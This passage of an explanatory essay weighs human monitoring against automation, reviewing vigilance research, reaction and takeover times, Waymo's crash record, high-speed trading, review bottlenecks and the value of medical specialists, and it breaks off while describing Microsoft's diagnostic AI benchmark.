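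The rule did not hold up well. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority. The average effect size was 0.71. (They divided each fall by the residual variation within the experiment, which is usually smaller than the variation between people, so this figure is not comparable with an ordinary Hedges' g.) The average was 0.74 in 30 conditions where people compared simple stimuli side by side at a high rate, without relying on memory. Event rate still mattered. For simple sensory judgements from memory, the predicted loss rose from nearly zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

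### The challenge to sensitivity loss

Most of these calculations depend on false alarms, which observers in vigilance experiments rarely make. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion should lower both hits and false alarms, but if false alarms are already near zero, they can barely fall, and the result looks like a loss of sensitivity.

For example, suppose an observer raises no false alarms in either half of a watch. The formula for d′ is undefined when a rate is exactly zero, so the researcher substitutes a small rate, say 0.1%, for which z is −3.1. If the hit rate falls from 84% in the first half to 69% in the second, the calculated d′ falls from 4.1 to 3.6. A change of criterion alone could have produced the entire fall in d′.

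Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues in which people watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group, the researchers mixed in the names of creatures without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers analysed all the words together, people's sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, seemed to decline over time. When they compared only the targets with the tempting non-targets, they found that people became more cautious over time but no less able to tell the two apart. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the older literature. That complaint is fair, because Thomson and colleagues' argument applies mainly to short, easy tasks with few false alarms.

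A newer method varies how strong the targets are. Someone whose sensitivity has fallen will miss more of the faint targets but still catch the obvious ones, while someone whose attention has lapsed will miss obvious ones too. McCarley and Yamani used this method in 2021 and found that sensitivity fell, the criterion became stricter and lapses increased. When other researchers applied it to a large existing data set, they attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to lapses. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a newer paper by McCarley and others that finds changes in bias, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity.

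Attention can lapse even while people are looking at the task. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018), students spent 40 minutes judging pairs of letters, comparing them either with each other or with a remembered rule, while a camera tracked their eyes. As time went on, they took longer to move from one letter to the other, and longer still to respond after seeing both. The researchers attribute this to interruptions in thinking that each last tens of milliseconds. Accuracy declined more in the memory task than in the comparison task only when the researchers counted responses after a deadline as errors. This suggests that some older evidence of a special weakness in memory tasks may have reflected slower responses.

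Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out loss of sensitivity in every situation, and they want the older comparisons redone with methods that avoid these artefacts. They seem right not to rule it out for fast, demanding tasks. For other tasks, the recent evidence points instead to lapses of attention and to people becoming more cautious about reporting a signal. An employer has a better chance of correcting either of these than a loss of sensitivity.

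### Tired, bored or unwilling

According to overload accounts, monitoring uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them, so attention should decline more steeply when the task is harder or faster, and when people are short of sleep. Underload accounts attribute the decline to dull work. People become bored, respond mechanically and think about something else, so the decline should be worse when little happens, and variety should help. On motivational accounts, people have the same resources throughout but keep weighing the task against other things they could be doing or thinking about. Rewards and interest should then reduce the decline, and someone with two tasks may improve at one while neglecting the other.

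Decent evidence suggests that monitoring is tiring. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people rate the workload of monitoring higher than that of mental arithmetic, mostly because of mental demand and frustration. Their stress hormones also rise, and in one 40-minute experiment their ratings of fatigue more than doubled. These findings don't prove that people run out of a mental resource, because boredom can be stressful too.

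Minds also appear to wander more as a task goes on. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025) asked 310 students to press a key for every digit except 3, and interrupted them 15 times in 10 minutes to ask where their attention was. From the first third of the task to the last, an index of accuracy fell by 7% and ratings of mind wandering rose by 26%. The students whose accuracy fell most tended to report the largest rise in mind wandering (r = −0.48), but the study can't show which change came first. The task is also an unusual test of vigilance, because students had to withhold a habitual key press, whereas a radar operator has to respond to a rare signal.

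Students who said they were motivated or interested had steadier response times, and their attention drifted less. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite this as evidence that motivation reduces the decline in performance, but Schwartzman and colleagues found no significant effect of motivation on the decline in accuracy. Hemmerich and colleagues report that rewards during a watch improve performance only briefly.

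Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tried to separate the three accounts by having people detect targets while doing a driving-based tracking task. They expected overload to impair performance when targets came quickly, and underload to impair it when targets came slowly. Across two experiments with 123 people, performance declined on some measures but not others, especially at the faster rate, and they concluded that all three accounts had some support. This may mean that the accounts' predictions are not different enough to test against each other. Some theorists combine overload and underload, proposing that performance is best at a moderate level of demand. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people doing a moderately demanding task showed no decline, but researchers have not always been able to replicate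 the result.

A stricter criterion may need no such explanation. Targets are usually rarer than people expect at first, so people report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that supports this idea. The adjustment is much the same as in the low-prevalence effect. If so, some of the decline in laboratory studies comes from newcomers learning how rare targets are, and experienced workers, who already know, should show less of it.

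### What makes the decline larger or smaller

How fast background events arrive probably matters most. A quality inspector watching parts on a conveyor belt will usually miss more faulty ones when the belt runs faster, even if the same number of faulty parts arrive each hour. Irregular timing also makes people miss more, because they can't take short rests between events. In the experiments that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, people did better with signals that were louder, brighter, more frequent or more predictable, and with sounds rather than pictures. Longer signals also helped, up to about four seconds.

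Making monitoring tasks more complex has had contradictory effects. When Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, but people missed many signals throughout, so a lack of decline doesn't necessarily mean that people are performing well.

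Practice can greatly reduce the decline in attention. Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials until they could recognise certain targets almost automatically. Their performance on those targets then stayed stable throughout the session, but it declined when targets still required deliberate effort. Many vigilance experiments test students who have only just learned the task, so they may overstate the decline in people who do it for a living.

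Sleep loss greatly impairs attention. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100% after 6 hours without sleep to 70% after 66. This is also a human limit, but it depends on how long people have been awake, so a well-rested replacement would not have it.

### Does it happen at work?

Hemmerich and colleagues discuss an argument by Hancock that the vigilance decrement is largely something experimenters create by forcing people to do a pointless task at a pace they didn't choose. They disagree, and cite declines in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving. (Klein and Feltmate add that jumping spiders also respond less as time goes on, and that caffeine helps them. But the spiders hadn't chosen the task either.)

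Attention does decline in the experiments that most closely imitate real monitoring. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, 52 people each watched a simulated air traffic display for two hours. The screen always showed 16 aircraft, and 10 times in each half-hour the text beside one of them changed in a way that participants had to report. Participants took longer to notice these changes as the session went on. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) reviews the research with a similar job, sentry duty, in mind. In an earlier experiment, Johnson and McMenemy had soldiers stand in a foxhole position for three hours and fire a simulated rifle at pop-up silhouettes. The soldiers became slower to detect the targets, and the researchers recommended limiting sentry duty to an hour or less.

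Studies of factory inspection are closer to real work than laboratory simulations are. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 new studies, roughly half of them from industry. Across all the studies, observers consistently became stricter over time about what they would report as a signal. Few studies found a loss of sensitivity, and where they did, it was around 20%.

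Studies of automated driving have consistently found that drivers become worse at detecting critical events over time. These drivers have less to do than a person steering the car, and watching a machine that usually needs no help is a particularly hard form of monitoring. Hemmerich and colleagues also note that inattention causes almost a third of fatal road accidents. That figure is evidence of a vigilance decrement only if those accidents become more likely as the drive goes on, because drivers can be inattentive in their first minute.

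Airport screening officers also miss threats in baggage, and Hemmerich and colleagues list this among the failures that researchers link to attention. But threats are extremely rare, and rarity alone makes people miss more of them from the start of a shift. To show that long shifts cause officers to miss more, a study would need to compare the same officers' miss rates at the beginning and end of their shifts.

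Radiology is the clearest exception. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of people reading mammograms in which the ability to detect signs of cancer did not decline with time. They suggest that the stakes kept the readers attentive. That may be part of the reason, but the wartime radar observers' performance declined even though their stakes were high too. A more likely reason is that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, so a brief lapse in attention only delays the reading, while the same lapse can make a radar operator miss a submarine. Broadbent concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline when the signals are not fleeting, and people also do better when they set their own pace.

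This matters for the economic argument because most office work is more like reading a mammogram than watching a radar screen. Shalev compares the clock test to looking for spelling mistakes in a long text, but a reader whose mind wanders can go back to the text. People checking contracts or spreadsheets make errors, and may well make more when tired, but Mackworth's curve is weak evidence of how many. It applies best to jobs where the thing to be spotted soon disappears, such as watching a live camera feed.

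### What breaks and feedback recover

Even in those jobs, an employer can recover much of the loss. Mackworth's half-hour break fully restored performance, but it is expensive because two people have to share one post. Shorter breaks can help too. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock-like device and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. A group that had a 30-second interruption every five minutes showed much less decline in detections and much less slowing. Those interruptions take up about a tenth of the working time.

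Rotating people between tasks is cheaper than resting them, but it may work less well. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted people during a visual monitoring task and gave them either a complete rest, a different monitoring task with letters and digits, or more of the same task. The complete rest helped most. An employer who rotates staff from one screen to another probably won't get the full benefit of a break. Alternating screen work with something active might work better, though this experiment doesn't establish that.

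Feedback reduces the decline in attention without taking people off the job for long. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did an 18-minute monitoring task. The fall in d′ from the first block to the last had an effect size of 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with periodic feedback. The people who received feedback also kept up their hits better and became less cautious than the others. Outside the laboratory, nobody can tell guards which intruders they have just missed. The employer would have to plant known targets, which would also make targets less rare.

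Most of the experiments are short, and few compare the cost of breaks with the cost of misses, so it is uncertain how much these measures would save in a given workplace. But an employer considering the software should compare it with a rested person as well as a tired one. If it detects more than a rested person does in the first half-hour of a watch, the case for using it doesn't depend on fatigue. If it outperforms only someone near the end of a two-hour watch, a better rota might close the gap for less money.

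## How slow are people, and when does speed decide the result?

Even a rested person paying full attention needs time to respond. Computers can respond much faster, and changing work schedules won't close the gap, so speed seems the simplest argument for taking people out of the loop. Whether the delay matters depends on how much time the work allows.

### From a signal to a response

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into stages. The driver notices a signal, works out what it means, chooses what to do, moves hands and feet into position, and steers or brakes.

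People respond fastest in a simple reaction, which involves only one signal and one response, such as pressing a button as soon as a light comes on. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton reported times below 190 milliseconds (ms) in young people. Modern studies usually find slower reactions, but in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) attribute part of the difference to delays in the computers that take the measurements. They built a test with more accurate timing, on which people aged 18 to 82 averaged 238 ms, with a standard deviation of only 28 ms, according to *The Effects of Repeated Testing, Simulated Malingering, and Traumatic Brain Injury*.

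Choosing between responses takes longer. Hick's law, which the psychologist William Hick proposed in 1952, gives the average time *T* when there are *n* equally likely signals, each with its own response:

*T* = *a* + *b* log₂(*n* + 1)

Here *a* is the time for everything except the choice, and *b* is the extra time each time *n* + 1 doubles, often about 150 ms. If *a* is 90 ms, a person takes 240 ms with one signal, 390 ms with three and 540 ms with seven. Practice reduces *b*, and when the right response is obvious, such as pressing with whichever finger feels a buzz, extra options add almost no time. The law therefore applies best to arbitrary pairings of signal and response that people have just learned.

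Drivers seldom know when they will have to brake. Marc Green reviewed studies of braking times in 2000 and estimated that drivers typically take about 0.7 seconds to respond when they expect to brake, 1.25 seconds when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, and 1.5 seconds when something surprising happens, such as a car pulling out from the side. The table shows how far a car travels at 100 km/h before the driver responds. The machine's time of 0.1 seconds is an illustration, not a measurement of a particular car.

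| Response | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Machine (illustration) | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Simple reaction | 0.24 s | 7 m |
| Braking when expecting to | 0.7 s | 19 m |
| Braking when the car ahead brakes | 1.25 s | 35 m |
| Braking after a surprise | 1.5 s | 42 m |

Hard braking at 8 m/s² stops a car from 100 km/h in 48 m. Including the distance travelled before braking, the machine needs 51 m to stop (3 + 48) and the surprised driver needs 90 m (42 + 48). If the obstacle is 51 m away, the machine will just stop in time, while the driver will hit it at about 90 km/h.

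The driver could also have stopped within 51 m by travelling at 68 km/h. People can make up for slow reactions by slowing down or leaving a longer gap, although this makes the journey longer.

### Taking control back from a machine

Some automated cars drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to resume control after such a request, or after a hazard appears. Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 experiments on takeover time, with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators.

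Drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 76 m. The averages for each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Their standard deviation was 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between conditions, not between individual drivers. In the slowest condition, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, they only had to brake for a bright red stop sign, which took 0.87 seconds.

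Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert by sound instead of by sight only | −1.41 s |

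(The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from five or fewer studies each.)

Slow reflexes explain little of the delay. Drivers took longer to respond when they had more time available, probably because they used it to check their mirrors and settle into position. Age had no consistent effect, although older people have slower simple reactions. Putting down a phone and reaching for the wheel can take longer than noticing and understanding the alert. A manufacturer can shorten these delays with a better alert, some practice for drivers and a rule against handheld devices.

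Average takeover time is also the wrong measure of safety. Suppose a car gives its drivers 7 seconds to take over. If every driver takes 4 seconds, nobody runs out of time. If 98 out of 100 take 2 seconds and the other two are asleep and take 20, the average falls to 2.4 seconds, but two drivers fail to take over in time. Zhang and colleagues argue that rare, very slow responses also determine the risk of a crash in real takeovers. Some experiments also left out drivers who never responded, so their averages are too low.

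In several of the studies, drivers who had little time to take over responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that cars give drivers 5 to 15 seconds of warning before they must take over. Experiments commonly use seven seconds, but some researchers doubt that this is enough for most drivers. If the warning comes very early, drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues want cars to adjust the warning to the driver and the situation. They also caution against relying on simulators. In 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported from real cars, the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds. Those drivers may well have been professionals who were watching the road, in which case we can't infer much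 from the figure about how quickly a commuter watching a film would take over.

At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 m in seven seconds and more than 400 m in 15 seconds. To use a person as a backup, the car has to detect that far ahead that it will need help. If it doesn't, the driver gets no warning and has to notice the problem unaided, after a long period with nothing to do.

### Is it attention or reflexes?

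A machine could be safer than a person because it reacts faster, or because it always watches the road, stays sober and keeps to the speed limit. A careful person could match everything but the faster reactions. Crash statistics combine both effects, so researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built a model of a human driver to separate them.

Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", represents a driver who is unimpaired and always looking at the danger. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no real driver performs at this level, because everyone looks away sometimes, for example to adjust the controls.

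Waymo took the model's response times from recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The simulated driver starts with an expectation, for example that an oncoming car will wait before turning, and responds once enough evidence has built up that the expectation is wrong, so its reaction time is not fixed. It then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in emergencies.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. After the researchers removed unsuitable cases, such as those on faster roads, 72 crashes remained, with 91 drivers to replace.

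In 72 of the 91 simulations, the software avoided the crash without any emergency manoeuvre. These included all 52 in which it replaced the driver who had caused the danger, for example by running a red light, because it didn't repeat what that driver had done. In three other simulations, another car hit the software's car from behind and the software could do nothing. Fast reactions could therefore have helped in only the remaining 16.

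The researchers reran those 16 crashes with the attentive NIEON driver taking over at the moment of danger. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the crashes and the attentive driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the attentive driver by 84%, about nine-tenths as much. But faster responses removed more than half of the risk that the attentive driver left, cutting it from 16% of the original to 7%. In three of the six crashes that the attentive driver failed to prevent, it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact.

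The simulated attentive driver also started with the speed and position of Waymo's car just before the danger arose, so it benefited from the software's careful driving. An attentive person who was speeding would have done worse. The result is a fair estimate of what reflexes add when everything else is equal, but it rests on 16 cases, and Waymo built the software, the simulator and the human model. The exercise also began with crashes that people had, so it can't reveal crashes that only a machine would cause.

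### The record on the road

Waymo also publishes its actual crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

People don't report all their crashes to the police, so Waymo's analysts raised the human rate of injury crashes in the comparison, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. They made no such correction for serious injuries. They also adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most.

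The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the US insurers' research body, made its own comparison from federal crash reports. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the cars had driven too little for a reliable figure.

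Two independent groups of researchers thus found almost the same reduction in injury crashes. In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out that the benchmark in both studies is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Jacobs adds that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, which suggests that Waymo's cars spend more of their time on slow streets.

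Waymo's advantage varies by type of crash, which gives some hint of where it comes from. In Waymo's figures, there were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle ran into the back of another (88 rather than 169). Other drivers probably caused many of the rear-end crashes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. Attention, caution and quick braking all help to prevent rear-end crashes, so these figures can't separate their effects.

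Waymo's safety figures also leave out freeways, where the company has had trouble. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that another tried the next day to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. Nobody was hurt in the construction zone. Similar incidents had already led Waymo to pause the service in May and recall 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

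Faster reactions would not have prevented any of this. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that automated cars are still safer than human drivers but often can't understand context, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Most people who see a police car weaving slowly across the lanes will realize they should stay behind it, even if it takes them a few seconds.

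Some driving software fails to react to hazards. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested six AI driving models, none of them Waymo's. They edited recordings from real drives to put a pedestrian or a stationary car in the vehicle's path, half a second to two seconds ahead, and compared each model's planned path with its plan for the unedited scene. An ordinary object detector spotted the additions in over 99% of the images, but four of the six models barely changed their plans. Even in the best case, with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead, the plan led to a collision 62% of the time.

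Two of the models output their reasoning as text. Often the text identified the pedestrian, but the model still planned to drive on. Another model learned to brake hard after brief extra training on edited scenes, and it also did so in real scenes with real hazards. The test looked at a single four-second plan, whereas a moving car would keep updating its plan and might brake later. Still, processing an image in a fraction of a second gives a computer no advantage over a slow driver if it doesn't then brake.

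### Racing other machines

A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds is slow but still useful, whereas in electronic trading a person can be too slow to take part. For example, a fund and a futures contract that both track the same American share index should move together. When one moves first, a trader can profit by buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one before the prices line up again. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that these chances typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, both too short for a person to press a button.

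A firm that wants this money has to leave people out of each trade, but that doesn't necessarily make the market work better. Budish and colleagues found that the average profit per opportunity hardly changed as trading sped up, because firms were racing each other for the same trades. They proposed that exchanges collect orders and match them at short fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that a lead of a few milliseconds would be worth very little.

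Speed also increases the damage a mistake can do. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order against the firm by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened, an old, unused program on that server started up and kept sending orders without detecting that they had already been filled. It made more than 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

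Knight's staff were on the loop, watching the software trade. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This set off the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse.

Knight was losing about $170,000 a second, but quicker reflexes would have saved little because the staff needed most of the 45 minutes to work out what was wrong. A person can supervise a fast machine only if there is enough time to notice a fault, understand it and stop it before the damage is done. Knight's staff didn't have that time, so an automatic limit that stopped trading once the firm's positions grew too large would have been a more useful safeguard. A second technician might have prevented the loss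 altogether by checking the installation, which could have been done without time pressure.

### When approval takes longer than the work

Most businesses don't compete in milliseconds, but a slow human step can still cancel out most of the benefit of faster software. Suppose software drafts a reply to an insurance claim in one minute and an employee takes five minutes to approve it. If the software becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 6 minutes to 5.1, so the pair handles only 18% more claims. Even if the software took no time at all, the gain would be 20%.

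This is an example of Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. If a step takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

In the insurance example *p* is 1/6 and *s* is 10, which gives 1.18.

The law helps explain why the pressure to remove people grows as machines improve. Dropping the approval step would make the process 6 times faster with the original software, but 51 times faster with the faster software, because approval now takes up 98% of the time. The employee is no slower than before and may be catching just as many mistakes.

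The employer can also save time without dropping the approval entirely. If the employee checks only one claim in ten, the average time per claim falls to 0.6 minutes, which is ten times faster than the original process. This works well if the employer can tell which claims are risky, but any mistakes in the other nine will get through. The employee could instead check every claim while the software drafts the next, but the firm would still complete only 12 claims an hour, however fast the software became. To do more, it would have to hire more people or give them less to check.

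In computer security, too, AI can now find flaws much faster than people repair them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports on a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. By that count, about 4% had been fixed.

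Some of the other reports may have been recent, so the eventual share could be much higher. But maintainers generally have to confirm a flaw, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else, and finding more flaws doesn't speed up any of those steps. The delay matters because attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime. AI could also write many of the repairs, but somebody would still have to decide whether to trust them, because a bad repair can break a program for everyone who uses it.

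### Work that can wait

Reaction time hardly matters in a great deal of work. A radiologist can take another ten seconds over a mammogram, or a lawyer can read a clause twice, without harming anyone. The same is true of auditing accounts, assessing job applications and approving most loans. An employer who wants to automate this kind of work needs a reason other than slow human reactions, such as accuracy or the cost of people's time.

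Delays of hours or days can matter, but they often come from waiting in a queue and not from the person's own speed. Suppose cases arrive at random and a reviewer needs five minutes for each on average, sometimes more and sometimes less. Under the standard assumptions of queueing theory, the average time from arrival to decision is

5 minutes / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of the day the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy half the time will return a case in 10 minutes on average. One who is busy 95% of the time will take 100 minutes, although the review itself still takes only five. If a second reviewer shares that queue, the average falls to about 6.5 minutes, but each of them will then be idle for about half the day, and the employer has to pay for that too.

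## Do specialists outperform generalists, and does AI escape the choice between them?

A reviewer with plenty of time can still get a case wrong because they don't know enough about it. Nobody can learn all of medicine or law, so employers divide the work among specialists and then pay to combine their work. If one AI system could hold specialist knowledge of many fields, employers would avoid much of that expense.

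### Why people specialise

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) assumes for simplicity that everyone starts with the same abilities. People then become better at whatever they concentrate on. A full-time surgeon gets more practice than a doctor who operates occasionally, and has more reason to study surgery because they can use what they learn in more operations.

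Suppose *n* people split a job equally. Each can spend *n* times as long on each of their own tasks as someone who does the whole job alone, and can use some of that time to learn. The benefit per person, *B*, therefore rises with *n*, and also with the general knowledge available, *H*. But people who depend on each other have to communicate, and some will misunderstand, shirk or hold out for a larger share. This coordination cost per person, *C*, also rises with *n*. Net output per person is

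*y* = *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*)

and the best team size is the point where one more member would add as much to *C* as to *B*.

As an invented example, let *B* be 10√*n* and *C* be *n* − 1. Someone working alone produces 10. In a team of 25, each person produces 50 − 24 = 26, the most for any team size. In a team of 100, the specialists are more skilled still, but coordination reduces each person's output to 100 − 99 = 1. If coordination took away half as much, the best team size would be 100, and each person would produce 100 − 49.5 = 50.5.

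As knowledge grows, it also favours narrower specialists, because there is more to gain from studying one part of it. Becker and Murphy note that at most 15% of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with over 75% of American physicians when they wrote.

The difficulty of coordinating specialists explains why specialisation stops where it does. Most paediatricians don't specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several specialists. Some do specialise in diseases such as cancer, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. Some people, such as economists who also take a law degree, study for years to avoid coordinating with someone else.

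### How much better are specialists?

Becker and Murphy's surgeon is hypothetical, but others have measured the effect. In a 2003 study of about 474,000 surgical patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, John Birkmeyer and colleagues compared surgeons who rarely performed an operation with those who performed it often, adjusting for differences between the patients. Patients of the less practised surgeons had 3.6 times the odds of dying after removal of part of the pancreas, but 1.24 times the odds after lung surgery. Practice may not explain all of the difference, because good surgeons also attract more patients.

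Radiology allows a more direct comparison, because a specialist can reread a scan that a general radiologist has already reported on. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology,a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covers 46 studies of second readings. The table gives the share of scans on which the specialist disagreed in a way that mattered for the patient.

| Scans that specialists reread | Number | Important disagreements |
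|---|---|---|
| Children's scans, at a children's hospital | 773 | 22% |
| Neurological CT and MRI, British study | 506 | 13% |
| Neurological CT and MRI, American study | 4,534 | 7.7% |
| Head CT for suspected stroke | 560 | 0.7% |
| Emergency head CT | 1,081 | 0.4% |

Researchers could check some of the disagreements against a later diagnosis. In those, the specialist's reading was more accurate in 90% of the children's cases and 84% of the American neurological cases. If 84% holds for all the disagreements in the American study, specialists would improve about 65 reports per 1,000 scans and make at most 12 worse.

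Some of the improvement comes from having a second reading, whoever does it. In another study in the review, neuroradiologists reread 1,000 scans already reported by other neuroradiologists at the same institution and found important differences in 2%. That is well below 7.7% or 13%, so specialist knowledge probably accounts for much of the gap, though colleagues at one hospital may also agree more often because they share habits.

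The cases in these studies are often unusually hard. In *Discrepancies between community interpretations and emergency radiology re-interpretation of imaging exams*, Crone, VanZant and colleagues (2025) examined 301 scans of injured patients whom 29 other hospitals had transferred to a major trauma centre. The centre's emergency radiologists reread the scans and made changes that affected treatment in 8.6% of them. In nearly half of those, the only effect was a further scan, but the second reading led to surgery or another procedure for seven patients. Hospitals transfer their worst cases, so the rate among all injured patients is presumably lower.

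The second readers could also see the first report, which tends to hide disagreements. Crone and colleagues cite pooled major disagreement rates of 2.0% when readers had the original report and 12.1% when they didn't.

How much a specialist adds depends heavily on the question. *Impact of neuroradiologist second opinion on staging and management* reports that specialists changed the stage of head and neck cancers in 56% of cases, and that later surgery confirmed their readings 93% of the time. On the head scans in the table, however, specialists added almost nothing. A hospital that sent every scan to a specialist would mostly be paying for second readings that agreed with the first.

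Generalists also have to switch between kinds of work more often. In a 1995 experiment, Robert Rogers and Stephen Monsell had people alternate between classifying digits as odd or even and letters as vowels or consonants. People were slower and made more errors just after a switch, even when they knew it was coming and had about a second to prepare. The delay is a fraction of a second, so it can't matter much to a doctor who sees a new patient every 15 minutes. Losing track of a complicated case after an interruption probably does more harm, but simple experiments like this one don't measure that.

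### When breadth helps

Specialist knowledge improves judgment less when experts seldom find out whether they were right. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political and economic events from 284 experts over about two decades. Experts were hardly more accurate about their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. The worst forecasters tended to explain everything with one big idea, while the better ones drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily.

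Tetlock compared styles of thinking, and a specialist can think broadly, so his work doesn't directly compare specialists with generalists. But it suggests that years of study produce little forecasting skill without feedback. A surgeon often learns within days that an operation has gone wrong. Someone who wrongly predicts that a government will collapse in ten years may never have to explain the mistake, and by then circumstances will have changed too much to learn from it.

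Generalists are also useful because somebody has to decide which specialist a patient needs. A heart specialist may know far more than a family doctor about chest pain caused by the heart, but that knowledge is little help to a patient whose pain comes from the stomach.

### Microsoft's panel of doctors

Microsoft claims that "AI doesn't face the trade-off" between breadth and depth, according to *Microsoft's Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics* (Ticong, 2025). The company's evidence is a test of diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, and an expanded version appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026.

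The test uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model answers from the case file, but reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file doesn't contain a result, the model makes up a plausible one, because replying "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis against the published one. The researchers also add up what the tests would cost at American prices.

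Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has one language model play five doctors, which Microsoft calls a panel of physicians. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the work for consistency. None of the five is a cardiologist or a cancer specialist. The roles divide up the reasoning, and the same model supplies the medical knowledge for all of them.

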